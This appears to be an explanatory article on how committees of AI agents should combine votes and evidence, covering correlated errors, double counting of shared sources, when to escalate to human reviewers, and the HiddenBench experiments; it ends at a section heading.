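# How committees of AI agents can track evidence and shared biases, and decide when to abstain or escalate

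## What a committee of AI agents needs to know before it acts

A committee of AI agents is two or more agents whose outputs feed into one decision. An agent here is a language model with its own instructions and, in many systems, its own tools or documents. Developers use committees to check facts, review code, answer medical questions and screen applications, usually in the hope that one agent will catch another's mistake. How often that happens depends on where the agents got their information and how alike their errors are. The mathematics for studying both comes from eighteenth-century work on juries and twentieth-century work on pattern recognition.

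Suppose three agents examine a suspected flaw in a piece of security software and all conclude that it is real. Someone then has to decide whether to report it to the software's maintainers, who already receive many false reports that waste their time. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), a field report on a month of hunting for software defects with AI agents, says that the maintainers of the tool curl closed their bug bounty after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

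Agreement among agents is sometimes very weak evidence that they are right. In one of Agarwal's cases, three agents read the same specification and all read the bytes of a value in the wrong order. A more capable agent, starting without their notes, caught the mistake. In another case, ten reviewers unanimously endorsed a flaw that did not exist, and a single test of the running code disproved it. These are anecdotes from one operator, so they don't show how often unanimous answers are wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measures this using eight answers to each medical exam question from a small open model. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions from the MedQA benchmark, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them, or 13.4%. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

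### Ways of combining agents

Most committees vote, average, debate or use a judge. A vote picks the most common final answer, or accepts a proposal only if at least k of the n agents approve it. Averaging returns the mean of the agents' probabilities or numerical estimates. In a debate, the agents answer, then read one another's answers and may revise their own, for one or more rounds. A vote usually settles any remaining disagreement. A judge is an additional agent that reads the others' answers and reasoning and picks or writes the final answer.

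Debate can raise accuracy a great deal, though the number of debaters may matter little. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, ran 13 open models in teams of up to 30. On school mathematics problems, teams of five went from 34.1% correct to 61.9% after two rounds of revision. The gain was 26.5 points with one peer and 26.6 points with 29. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so much of the improvement probably came from a second chance to think.

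An LLM judge is not a reliable fix either. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two standard methods, majority vote and an LLM judge, in four multi-agent systems built on small models. Averaged over four benchmarks, the judge did slightly worse than majority vote in three of the systems and 0.1 points better in the fourth. With any method, the result depends on how much each agent adds to what the others have already contributed.

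### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes that amount exact. It is simplest in odds: a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Each evidence item (one observation, document or study, counted once however many agents cite it) has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the item if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Then

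odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

About a fifth of the roughly 171 suspected flaws in Agarwal's campaign survived review, so odds of 1 to 4 are a reasonable starting point for the flaw above. Suppose a careful reading of the code flags 80% of real flaws and 20% of imaginary ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Suppose also that a test of the running program is positive for 90% of real flaws and 10% of imaginary ones, a ratio of 9. If both are positive, the odds become 1/4 × 4 × 9 = 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

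Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the items are conditionally independent, which means that once an observer knows whether the flaw is real, the result of the reading doesn't help predict the result of the test. Across a mix of real and imaginary flaws, the two results will still tend to go together because both depend on whether the flaw is real. This is harmless, but multiplying is a mistake if they also go together for some other reason. For example, if the second item merely restates the first, anyone who has seen the first learns nothing from the second. The second item's ratio is then 1, so multiplying by 9 overstates the evidence.

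The same arithmetic shows when averaging works. Suppose three agents start from even odds, and each reports 80% after seeing an item of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the items are independent, the correct combined odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5%. The average of the reports is 80%, which is correct only if all three agents saw the same item.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic result on majority voting is the theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for an odd number of voters who each have the same probability of being right, above one half, and who are right or wrong independently of one another. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right rises and approaches certainty.

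If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such voters, the majority is right 90.1% of the time. When each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

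Condorcet's conclusion depends on voters being independent, and keeping them apart does not ensure that they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who never influence one another can still vote alike if common causes act on them, such as the same witness, the same concepts or the same noisy room. Theorists can instead assume only that votes are independent conditional on all the common causes. But the conclusion then requires voters to be more likely right than wrong even in cases where those causes mislead everybody, and there is seldom reason to believe that they are.

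How far language models fall short of independence is something one can measure. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They modelled each vote as a hidden score that either clears a bar or does not, and estimated how strongly the scores of two models correlate once the right answer is fixed. For open models from different families the average was about 0.6. In the simplest version of their model, where all agents are equally accurate and equally correlated, an infinitely large majority still errs with probability

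Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where p is one agent's accuracy, ρ the correlation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.6 this comes to about 25%. An unlimited supply of such agents would be right 75% of the time, which is worse than three independent ones. (Researchers also express this loss in effective votes, the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the actual ones.)

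### Three causes of dependence

Agents may depend on one another because they have the same evidence, share the same training or prompt, or influence one another.

Dietrich and List (2004) prove in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as such a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. They imagine an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have voted to acquit. The observer will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too, which Condorcet's independence condition rules out. For a committee of agents, suppose the evidence points to the truth in 90% of cases and each agent interprets it properly 70% of the time. A majority vote of three agents is then right in 0.9 × 0.784 + 0.1 × 0.216 = 72.7% of cases, a vote of nine is right in 82.1%,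 and no number of agents can exceed 90%.

Agents with different documents can still make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data, went through similar alignment training or work from the same prompt. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, describes models that agree even though they answer without communicating. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time.

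The extreme case is one model sampled repeatedly. Li and Hai found a median correlation of 1.00 between such samples, and taking a majority vote of three samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged numerical estimates of unknown quantities, errors common to all samples of a model made up about 87% of the squared error, and averaging removed only about 6% of the error.

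Agents influence one another when they read what the others write. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures in records of agents at work. In 1,913 of the records the agents settled on an answer too early, and in 1,053 they agreed because others agreed, grew more confident by reinforcing one another, or treated the consensus itself as evidence. These counts cover only failures, so they do not show how often discussions go wrong. The damage comes from agents passing on conclusions without the grounds for them. Discussion can also help, because an agent that reports a document the others lack gives them new evidence to reason from.

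The right remedy depends on the cause. Collecting votes before discussion prevents agents from influencing each other but doesn't address the other two causes. Using different models reduces the effect of common training, though the correlation of 0.6 between model families suggests that much of it remains. Neither helps if every agent read the same misleading document; in that case the committee has to count pieces of evidence instead of agents. In Agarwal's byte-order case, the document was apparently sound, since another agent read the same material and understood it. The three agents shared a misreading, which a second document might not have corrected.

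### Acting, abstaining, looking further or escalating

A committee that has reached an answer does not have to act on it. It can abstain (give no answer), seek more evidence, or escalate the case to a human or a higher-level process. The sensible choice is the one with the lowest expected loss.

Let p be the probability that the committee's answer is right and L the cost of an error. A correct action costs nothing, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Escalating costs c for the reviewer's time, and reviewers make mistakes too; if they err with probability h, escalation costs c + hL in all. The committee should act when

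(1 − p)L ≤ c + hL, that is, when p ≥ 1 − h − c/L.

With L = 100, c = 5 and h = 0.02, the right-hand side of the first inequality is 7, so acting requires p of at least 0.93. This threshold would rise to 0.95 if the reviewer were infallible and fall to 0.85 if the reviewer erred one time in ten, because consulting a less reliable reviewer is less useful.

This rule descends from the reject option in pattern recognition, for which Chow (1970) derived the optimal policy in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states that policy for a yes-or-no question. If declining to answer counts as 0.2 of an error, the machine should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, no when it is below 0.2, and decline in between. Later work on deferring to experts, such as Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators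 for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), allows for a reviewer who can be wrong. There, the penalty for deferring is the expert's error plus a penalty for asking. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same threshold for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one.

None of the quantities in the formula is as fixed as it looks. Shaikh assumes that the reviewer's accuracy does not depend on what the first agent has seen, but cases that are hard for a committee may well be hard for the reviewer too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) lets the expert's reliability change over time, and the threshold changes with it. The cost c is easier to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which is about content moderation, multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly rate.

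Abstaining can be added to the same comparison. If a is the loss from leaving a question unanswered, the committee should abstain when a is smaller than both (1 − p)L and c + hL. This may often be the case in medicine. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points.

More evidence is worth gathering when it could change the decision. After the code reading and the test, the probability of the suspected flaw, p, was 90%. Acting had an expected loss of 10 and escalating a loss of 7, so the committee should escalate. Suppose it could run another independent test with a ratio of 9. The result has an 82% chance of being positive, which would raise p to 98.8% and lead the committee to act, with an expected loss of 1.22. It has an 18% chance of being negative, which would lower p to 50%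 and lead the committee to escalate. The expected loss with the test is 0.82 × 1.22 + 0.18 × 7, or about 2.26, so the test is worth running if doing so adds a loss of less than 4.74. The test doesn't change p on average, which Shaikh points out is true of evidence in general, so the gain comes only from better decisions. Abraham Wald's sequential test, a classical statistical procedure, applies this idea by sampling until the evidence is decisive enough to stop.

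Language models do not reliably follow such a rule unprompted. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded whether they acted or escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at 91%. The decision therefore has to explicitly weigh the consequences of a wrong action against those of escalating.

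### When p assumes independence

The rule depends on an accurate p, and a committee that wrongly treats its members as independent will get p wrong. Suppose the three agents who agree that the flaw is real each have the error rates of the code reading above, so that each vote has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the committee assumes independence, the odds are 1/4 × 64 = 16 to 1 and p is 94.1%. This is above the 93% threshold, so the committee sends the report, with an apparent expected loss of 5.9. But if all three agents repeated one reading, the odds are 1/4 × 4 = 1 to 1 and p is 50%. The true expected loss from acting is then 50, about seven times the loss from escalating.

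Even a small chance that the votes are copies can reverse the decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the three votes are copies of one reading and a 90% chance that they are independent. Three yes votes then have probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.512 = 0.541 if the flaw is real and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.027 if it is not. The ratio drops from 64 to about 20, and p drops to 83%. Even a 1% chance of copying brings p down to 92.8%, just under the bar. Three independent false alarms coincide only 0.8% of the time, so a small chance of a shared mistake makes up a large part of the probability that the committee is unanimously wrong.

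Work on the reject option supports the same warning more generally. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if an agent's estimates are off by a constant amount, the expected cost grows with the size of that amount, whether the estimates are too high or too low.

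When Li and Hai chose voting thresholds by expected loss, assuming independence gave a different threshold from allowing for correlation in 40.9% of cases, but the average penalty was modest. On their scale, the average loss was 60.25 with a simple majority, 52.50 with the threshold chosen under independence, and 50.77 with the one that allowed for correlation. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing the threshold by expected loss, whether or not it allowed for correlation. A bad estimate of p probably matters less when choosing among a handful of vote counts, because it often leads to the same count or a neighbouring one. A committee that compares p itself with 0.93 lacks that protection, and if it cannot defend its estimate, it does better to set the threshold from past cases whose outcomes it knows.

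## Several agents citing the same source: how evidence gets counted twice

Estimates of p are often wrong because of double counting, which means treating several reports of one evidence item as if they were separate items. Suppose the three agents in the previous section, who each reported 80%, had all cited one study with a likelihood ratio of 4. Counting that study three times instead of once would raise the odds from 4 to 1 to 64 to 1, or about 98%, which is above the 93% threshold for acting.

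If the agents have nothing except that study, the committee can drop two of the reports. Usually, though, agents share some items and also hold private evidence, meaning items that only one agent has until it reports them. For example, two agents have both read the study, which has a ratio of 4. One also has an item with ratio 3, and the other has an item with ratio 0.5, which counts against the claim. Starting from even odds, they report 12 to 1 and 2 to 1. Multiplying the reports gives 24 to 1 (96%), but this counts the study twice. Dividing by 4 corrects this and gives 6 to 1 (86%), the same as 4 × 3 × 0.5.

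The same correction is easier to write in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplication turns into addition: 2.485 + 0.693 − 1.386 = 1.792, the logarithm of 6. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the rule for n agents:

combined log-odds = sum of the agents' log-odds − (n − 1) × log-odds from the shared information alone.

Each agent's odds are the shared odds times the likelihood ratio of its private evidence. Adding n agents' log odds therefore counts the shared part n times, and the subtraction removes the n − 1 extra copies. The shared part includes the starting odds and any documents that every agent read, because all the agents started from the same odds. Chu and Shen tested the rule on three agents who each had a private sensor reading that was right 70% of the time, plus a shared inspection of the same machine. With two Qwen models, the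 rule recovered the exact probability for all 32 combinations of readings.

The rule works only if the agents' private items are independent once the truth and the shared information are fixed. In a counterexample from the same paper, one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Each honestly reports a 50% chance of a match whatever it sees, so the committee can't calculate the answer from their reports. The rule also requires any shared item to be shared by every agent. If one agent has a study in common with a second agent and a different study in common with a third, the committee has to subtract each overlap separately, using a record of what each agent read.

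### Data incest

Engineers met this problem long before language models, in sensor networks whose stations pass estimates to one another. A station's estimate can come back to it as part of another station's estimate, and the station then treats it as new evidence. Engineers call this data incest. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, explain it with restaurant reviews. A diner posts a poor rating. A second diner reads it, is swayed and also posts a poor rating. The first diner takes the new rating as confirmation and posts another. If the original meal favoured the restaurant being bad by 3 to 1, and the second diner had no evidence to add, the first diner now puts the odds at 9 to 1.

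Hamdi and Krishnamurthy's remedy requires the administrator of the rating site to know which rating reached whom, and when. The administrator draws this as a graph in which each person at each moment is a separate point. Arrows run only forward in time, so the graph has no loops. The administrator can then trace which earlier ratings went into each new one and compute a public belief that uses each of them once. Sometimes this is impossible because someone receives two summaries that both contain a third person's rating but never receives the rating itself, so the number to subtract is missing. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy prove exactly which graphs allow double counting to be removed completely. They don't address the case where the administrator doesn't know the graph.

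Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997, was designed for unknown overlap. It combines two numerical estimates, a and b, whose covariance matrices A and B describe how large their errors are in each direction. The combined estimate c and its covariance C are

C⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

c = C(ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b),

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1, usually the one that makes C smallest. For independent errors the first line would be C⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + B⁻¹. Because the weights ω and 1 − ω add up to one, anything that went into both estimates counts once in total. If A and B do not understate the errors, C does not either, however the errors are correlated.

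Suppose one tracker locates a ship with an error variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and another tracker has the reverse. If their errors are treated as independent, the combined estimate has a variance of 0.9 in each direction. Covariance intersection with ω = ½ gives 1.8, which is still far better than relying on either tracker alone. If both trackers had a variance of 4 in every direction, the result would also be 4, so the second tracker would add nothing.

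The equivalent for probabilities is a weighted average of log-odds. In the example with ratios of 4, 3 and 0.5, equal weights give √(12 × 2) = 4.9 to 1, a little below the correct 6 to 1. Three reports of 80% combine to 80%, as they do with a plain average. The method is safe because it gives private evidence less than its full weight, so it greatly understates the combined evidence when the agents looked in different places.

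Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, extended this work to language models. In their set-up, a model turns each text into a simple observation, a Bayesian program updates a belief, and later agents see only the resulting decision. Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that after a finite number of steps, all the agents that follow make the same decision whatever they observe. When each observation is right 80% of the time, this happens once the public belief reaches 80%, because no single observation can then overturn it. In one run, agents judging whether a user was spreading hate speech settled on the wrong answer. This failure is the opposite of double counting, because the later agents' evidence never enters the public belief. Jain and Krishnamurthy also describe how data incest can arise among agents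 that work at different speeds, but leave its prevention to later research.

### What a second reading of the same source is worth

When two agents read the same document, the second may correct the first one's mistakes, so its report adds some evidence, but less than a new document would. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) measured how much. A small language model read memos about fictional companies and worked out each company's revenue from three figures, two of which needed some arithmetic. Each memo differed from the true revenue by a random amount, so each report contained both the memo's error and the model's own. Bara then pooled up to 32 reports on one memo into a 95% interval, treating them as independent. The interval contained the true revenue in 94.0% of 300 cases with one report but only 26.3% with 32, because it kept shrinking while the estimate hardly improved.

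A formula that allowed for the common memo kept this figure between 85.0% and 94.0%. The remaining shortfall arose mostly because the model tended to misread a given memo the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.72 between reading errors. Allowing for that too brought the figure to between 94.0% and 95.3%, although Bara decided to test this refinement only after the simpler formula had failed. Bara estimates that even an unlimited number of readings would reduce the variance of the error by only about 19%. But when 16 reports came from 16 different memos, treating them as independent did no harm.

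Bara proves that a committee cannot, in general, tell from the reports alone whether they share a source. Suppose two agents are each right 70% of the time and give the same answer. If one copied the other, the answer is 70% likely to be right. If they used separate evidence, it is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5% likely. The reports look the same in both cases, so any rule based only on the reports must be off by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them.

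Reports with similar wording may share a source, but wording can be a misleading clue. Bara grouped reports by how similar their written explanations were and counted each group as a source. Changing the style of the explanations moved the count by 1.4 on average, whereas going from one true source to four moved it by 0.04. Bara used deliberately artificial differences in style, so ordinary reports may be less misleading, but information about shared sources still has to come from somewhere other than the reports.

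### Following the rule and getting a better answer

When the committee knows which reports share a source, a common remedy is to instruct the model that combines the reports to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using puzzles for which they could compute the correct probability exactly.

Each puzzle has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that issue three reports each. Every report is right 65% of the time. The puzzles vary in the dependence δ, which is the correlation in correctness between any two reports from the same source. At δ = 0, reports from the same source err independently, and at δ = 1 they always agree. The prompt states δ, the starting probability and the rest of the mechanism, so the model has enough information to calculate the exact answer.

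One report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86. Suppose the odds start even and all six reports, three from each of two sources, are "yes". At δ = 0 the correct odds are 1.86⁶, about 41 to 1, or 97.6%. At δ = 1 they are 1.86², about 3.4 to 1, or 77.5%. At δ = 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source count as 1.70 independent ones, and the correct probability is 89%. Counting each source once gives 77.5% whatever δ is. If the committee needs 93% to act, counting each source once makes it escalate a case at δ = 0 that it should have settled, and counting all six reports makes it act at δ = 1 when it should have escalated.

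Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models 2,976 puzzles, 744 at each of four levels of δ, with and without an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. They measured agreement, the number of answers within 0.001 of what the rule gives, and gain, how much the instruction reduced the average squared distance from the exact probability. A negative gain means the answers got worse.

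| Model | Agreement at δ = 0 | Gain at δ = 0 | Gain at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 of 744 | −0.044 | 0.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 of 744 | −0.044 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 of 744 | −0.030 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 of 744 | +0.014 | +0.003 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly and did worse as a result. They had given the exact answer almost every time without it, so following a crude rule could only add error. Haiku tended to overcount. At δ = 1, it gave three agreeing reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones when the right weight was 1, so the instruction helped. At δ = 0, the right weight was 3, and the same instruction made Haiku discard good evidence.

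Luna was the exception, because it improved even though it mostly didn't follow the rule. Without the instruction, it often repeated the starting probability. Luna matched the rule's answer in 165 puzzles, but in 164 of them that answer was also the starting probability. In the 415 puzzles where the two differed, Luna matched the rule once. The instruction still led Luna to use the reports a little more. Its average error fell from 0.079 to 0.065, while following the rule exactly would have reduced it to 0.044. A developer who checked only whether the models followed the rule would have ranked them in the reverse order of how much they benefited.

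Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note, which explained that copies add nothing, while separate reports from one source may add something. This was safer, never making any of the four models worse by more than 0.0002, but at δ = 1 it improved Haiku by only 0.003, a tenth of the blunt instruction's improvement. Merely listing the reports under source headings made almost no difference on average. A better rule would also help. At δ = 0, taking the majority within each source has an error of 0.019, compared with 0.045 for taking each source's earliest report.

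The figures for individual models are descriptive because the team's two preregistered tests concerned other questions. A bigger limitation is that real committees are not told δ. With exact figures for dependence, both Opus and Sol came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in all 998 puzzles. When the team replaced those figures with one of four verbal levels, Opus did so in 319 puzzles and Sol in 435. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since the models had less information. For real use, Shao and colleagues suggest running past cases with known outcomes both with and without the instruction, then comparing the Brier scores (the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0). The difference between the two scores estimates the gain from the instruction even when nobody can compute the exact probability.

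### Telling a model that its sources overlap

A model can correctly identify that two reports share a source and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with publications from medical trials, which often produce a main report and several later analyses. One claim they tested was that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. The initial evidence was the main report of the STRIVE trial, and the addition was either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE. When they asked GPT-5.5 which addition was independent, it picked ARISE in all 10 calls. When they asked it in separate calls to judge the claim on all the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all five. The same happened with an asthma drug and a kidney drug, although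 the model handled plain repetition correctly.

Krishna and colleagues then gave the models trial identifiers and told them to combine the evidence trial by trial. On two further topics, GPT-5.5 went from making the error in 4 in 5 calls to making it in none, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, still made the error in every call. These results come from repeated calls on the same text for a handful of topics. The measured outcome is a label, so it doesn't show how much the extra credit changed the model's confidence in the claim.

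In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) examined a larger sample, 200,000 news articles, and found that 18.9% had a near-copy from another outlet. They then gave four models reports supporting 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had little else to rely on. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted as true. For the last column, a note said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

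| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The note made no significant difference to the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly to it, perhaps too strongly. Three reprints of one story provide as much evidence as the story itself, so the model's figure should have returned to 64%, not dropped to zero. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so overcorrecting in this way also means rejecting true claims. Part of the drop came from requiring a yes or no answer. When Metales and colleagues allowed "unsure" as an answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for every claim with the note, and for 89% of claims with a single report.

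Rewording weakened the effect of the note. When the three reports used different words and the note labeled them as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 36% of the false claims and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 97%. This matters for committees because agents seldom pass on a document word for word. All four models are older than the ones Shao and colleagues tested, and newer models may do better.

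Warnings about shared sources can also make language models give less weight to evidence that isn't shared. Shao and colleagues cite a measurement of this from *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which compared language models' combined judgments with exact posteriors. Statements about sources reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, which lowers the final odds by 4 to 11%.

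Telling a model that reports overlap is sometimes enough, depending on the model, the wording and how much the reports really share. The alternative is to do the counting outside the model. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the model only one report from each group of detected copies. For phi4, this cut the share of false claims accepted from around 60% to 9% for copies and 14% for rewrites, but it also lowered the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, the share of true claims accepted fell by 10 points.

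The filter can remove only the copies it detects. Matching text caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 rewrites by language models. A second test checked whether a report named any people, places or organisations that an earlier one had not. It separated the rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but caught only 17% of ordinary articles that drew on a common source. Shared sources should be easier to track in a committee of agents than in the news, because the developers control which documents each agent receives and can record them instead of guessing from the text.

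## Agents that each hold a different fact: the HiddenBench experiments

Giving each agent different documents avoids double counting, but every agent then has to report what it alone has read. Groups of people are often bad at this. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced an experimental design, the hidden profile, to test it. Every group member receives the same shared facts, which favour a wrong option, and some private facts, which reveal the right option only when the group combines them. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis of these experiments, which found that groups discussed the shared facts much more than the private ones and chose correctly less often than groups whose members all had every fact from the start.

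*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks that apply the design to committees of agents. In one task, four agents play village leaders who must choose where to evacuate after heavy rain.

| Destination | Known to all four agents | Known to one agent each |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there. Hotels are ready with supplies. | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream will release water in a minute. |
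| East Town | A tunnel leads there. The town offers shelter and volunteers. | Agent 3: the supply truck was heading to the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire blocks the supply truck. |
| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there. The school is usable but lacks privacy. A mudslide blocks the trails. | Nothing |

North Hill looks like the worst choice based on the shared facts, and no single private fact changes that. Agent 1 knows that the river is high but still below the bridge, and agent 2 doesn't know how high the river is, but their facts together mean that the bridge is about to flood. Agent 3 has no reason to think the tunnel is closed, and agent 4 doesn't know where the fire is, but their facts together mean that the fire has cut off the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by the driveway. If any one of the four agents doesn't share its fact,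 a wrong destination still looks reachable.

Better voting or averaging can't solve this task, because no agent's vote or probability reflects what the agents' separate facts mean together. The same was true of the two agents in Chu and Shen's example, who each knew one connector type. Chu and Shen also tested 60 cases of matching orders to products. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases, while forwarding the underlying specifications to one model did so in all 60.

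### Results for 15 models

Li and colleagues wrote three of the HiddenBench tasks, adapted five from experiments with people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 candidates for the rest. They tested the candidates on GPT-4.1 agents before any discussion. A candidate passed if the agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when each had only the shared facts and its own private ones. Fifty-seven candidates passed.

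The team ran each task ten times with each of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Before discussion, between 8% and 22% of agents chose correctly, depending on the model. After discussion, average accuracy was 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Every task has at least three options, so guessing would achieve roughly the same accuracy as discussion.

Models that did well alone did not always do well in committees. Gemini 2.5 Pro's committees scored highest, at 67.1%, but this was 31.0 points below its score with all the facts. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the gap was 75.0 points. Discussion made almost no difference for GPT-5 Nano.

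These figures don't show how often committees fail in ordinary work, because Li and colleagues selected tasks in which the shared facts are misleading. They also made sharing harder than necessary by limiting each message to one or two sentences and giving each agent its facts in a single shuffled list that didn't indicate which ones the others lacked.

People had similar difficulties with the three handwritten tasks. Li and colleagues recruited 96 participants in groups of four, gave them 15 minutes to chat, and paid them for correct answers.

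| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at drawing the conclusion from the full facts, but worse at bringing out those facts in discussion. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were only 24 groups of people and three tasks.

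### Getting the facts into the discussion

Letting agents talk for longer did not help much. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1 committees scored 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Telling agents to be cooperative left accuracy between 20% and 24%. Telling them that their information might differ raised it to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

Larger committees generally gained less from discussion. The improvement was 34.8 points with three agents, 25.0 with four and 0.6 with seven. But six agents gained more than five, and Li and colleagues used only five tasks for each of the larger sizes, so some of the decline may come from the tasks rather than committee size.

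Adding one agent instructed to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. The Gemini 2.5 Flash agents were already sharing their facts well on these tasks, and the dissent probably just interfered with that.

To find out whether agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them, Li and colleagues attached everything each agent knew to its first message on 18 tasks. They also tested a lighter, two-stage procedure. In the first stage, which lasts two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason the current favourite may be wrong. In the second, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes.

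| Model | Ordinary discussion | Everything revealed first | Two-stage procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 92.6% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 98.2% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | not tested | 74.3% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them. However, the baselines in the first column are oddly low compared with GPT-4.1's score of 32.1% on all 58 four-agent tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 55.0% on the whole benchmark. The two-stage procedure still beats those scores, but by smaller margins than in the table.

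Agents can reveal everything they know when each has a dozen short facts. This is less practical when each has a long document, and it may then be better to ask for what is needed. Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a table of up to 64 service decisions, and limited their messages to 64 tokens (word fragments). The committee was right in 74 of 100 cases when the second agent sent as much of the table as would fit, and in all 100 when the first agent asked for the entry for its error code. Writing the table more compactly removed this advantage. Asking also depends on the agent including the necessary details in its question, and a smaller Gemma model left out the error code in 32 of 50 cases.

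### How Consilience chooses the next question

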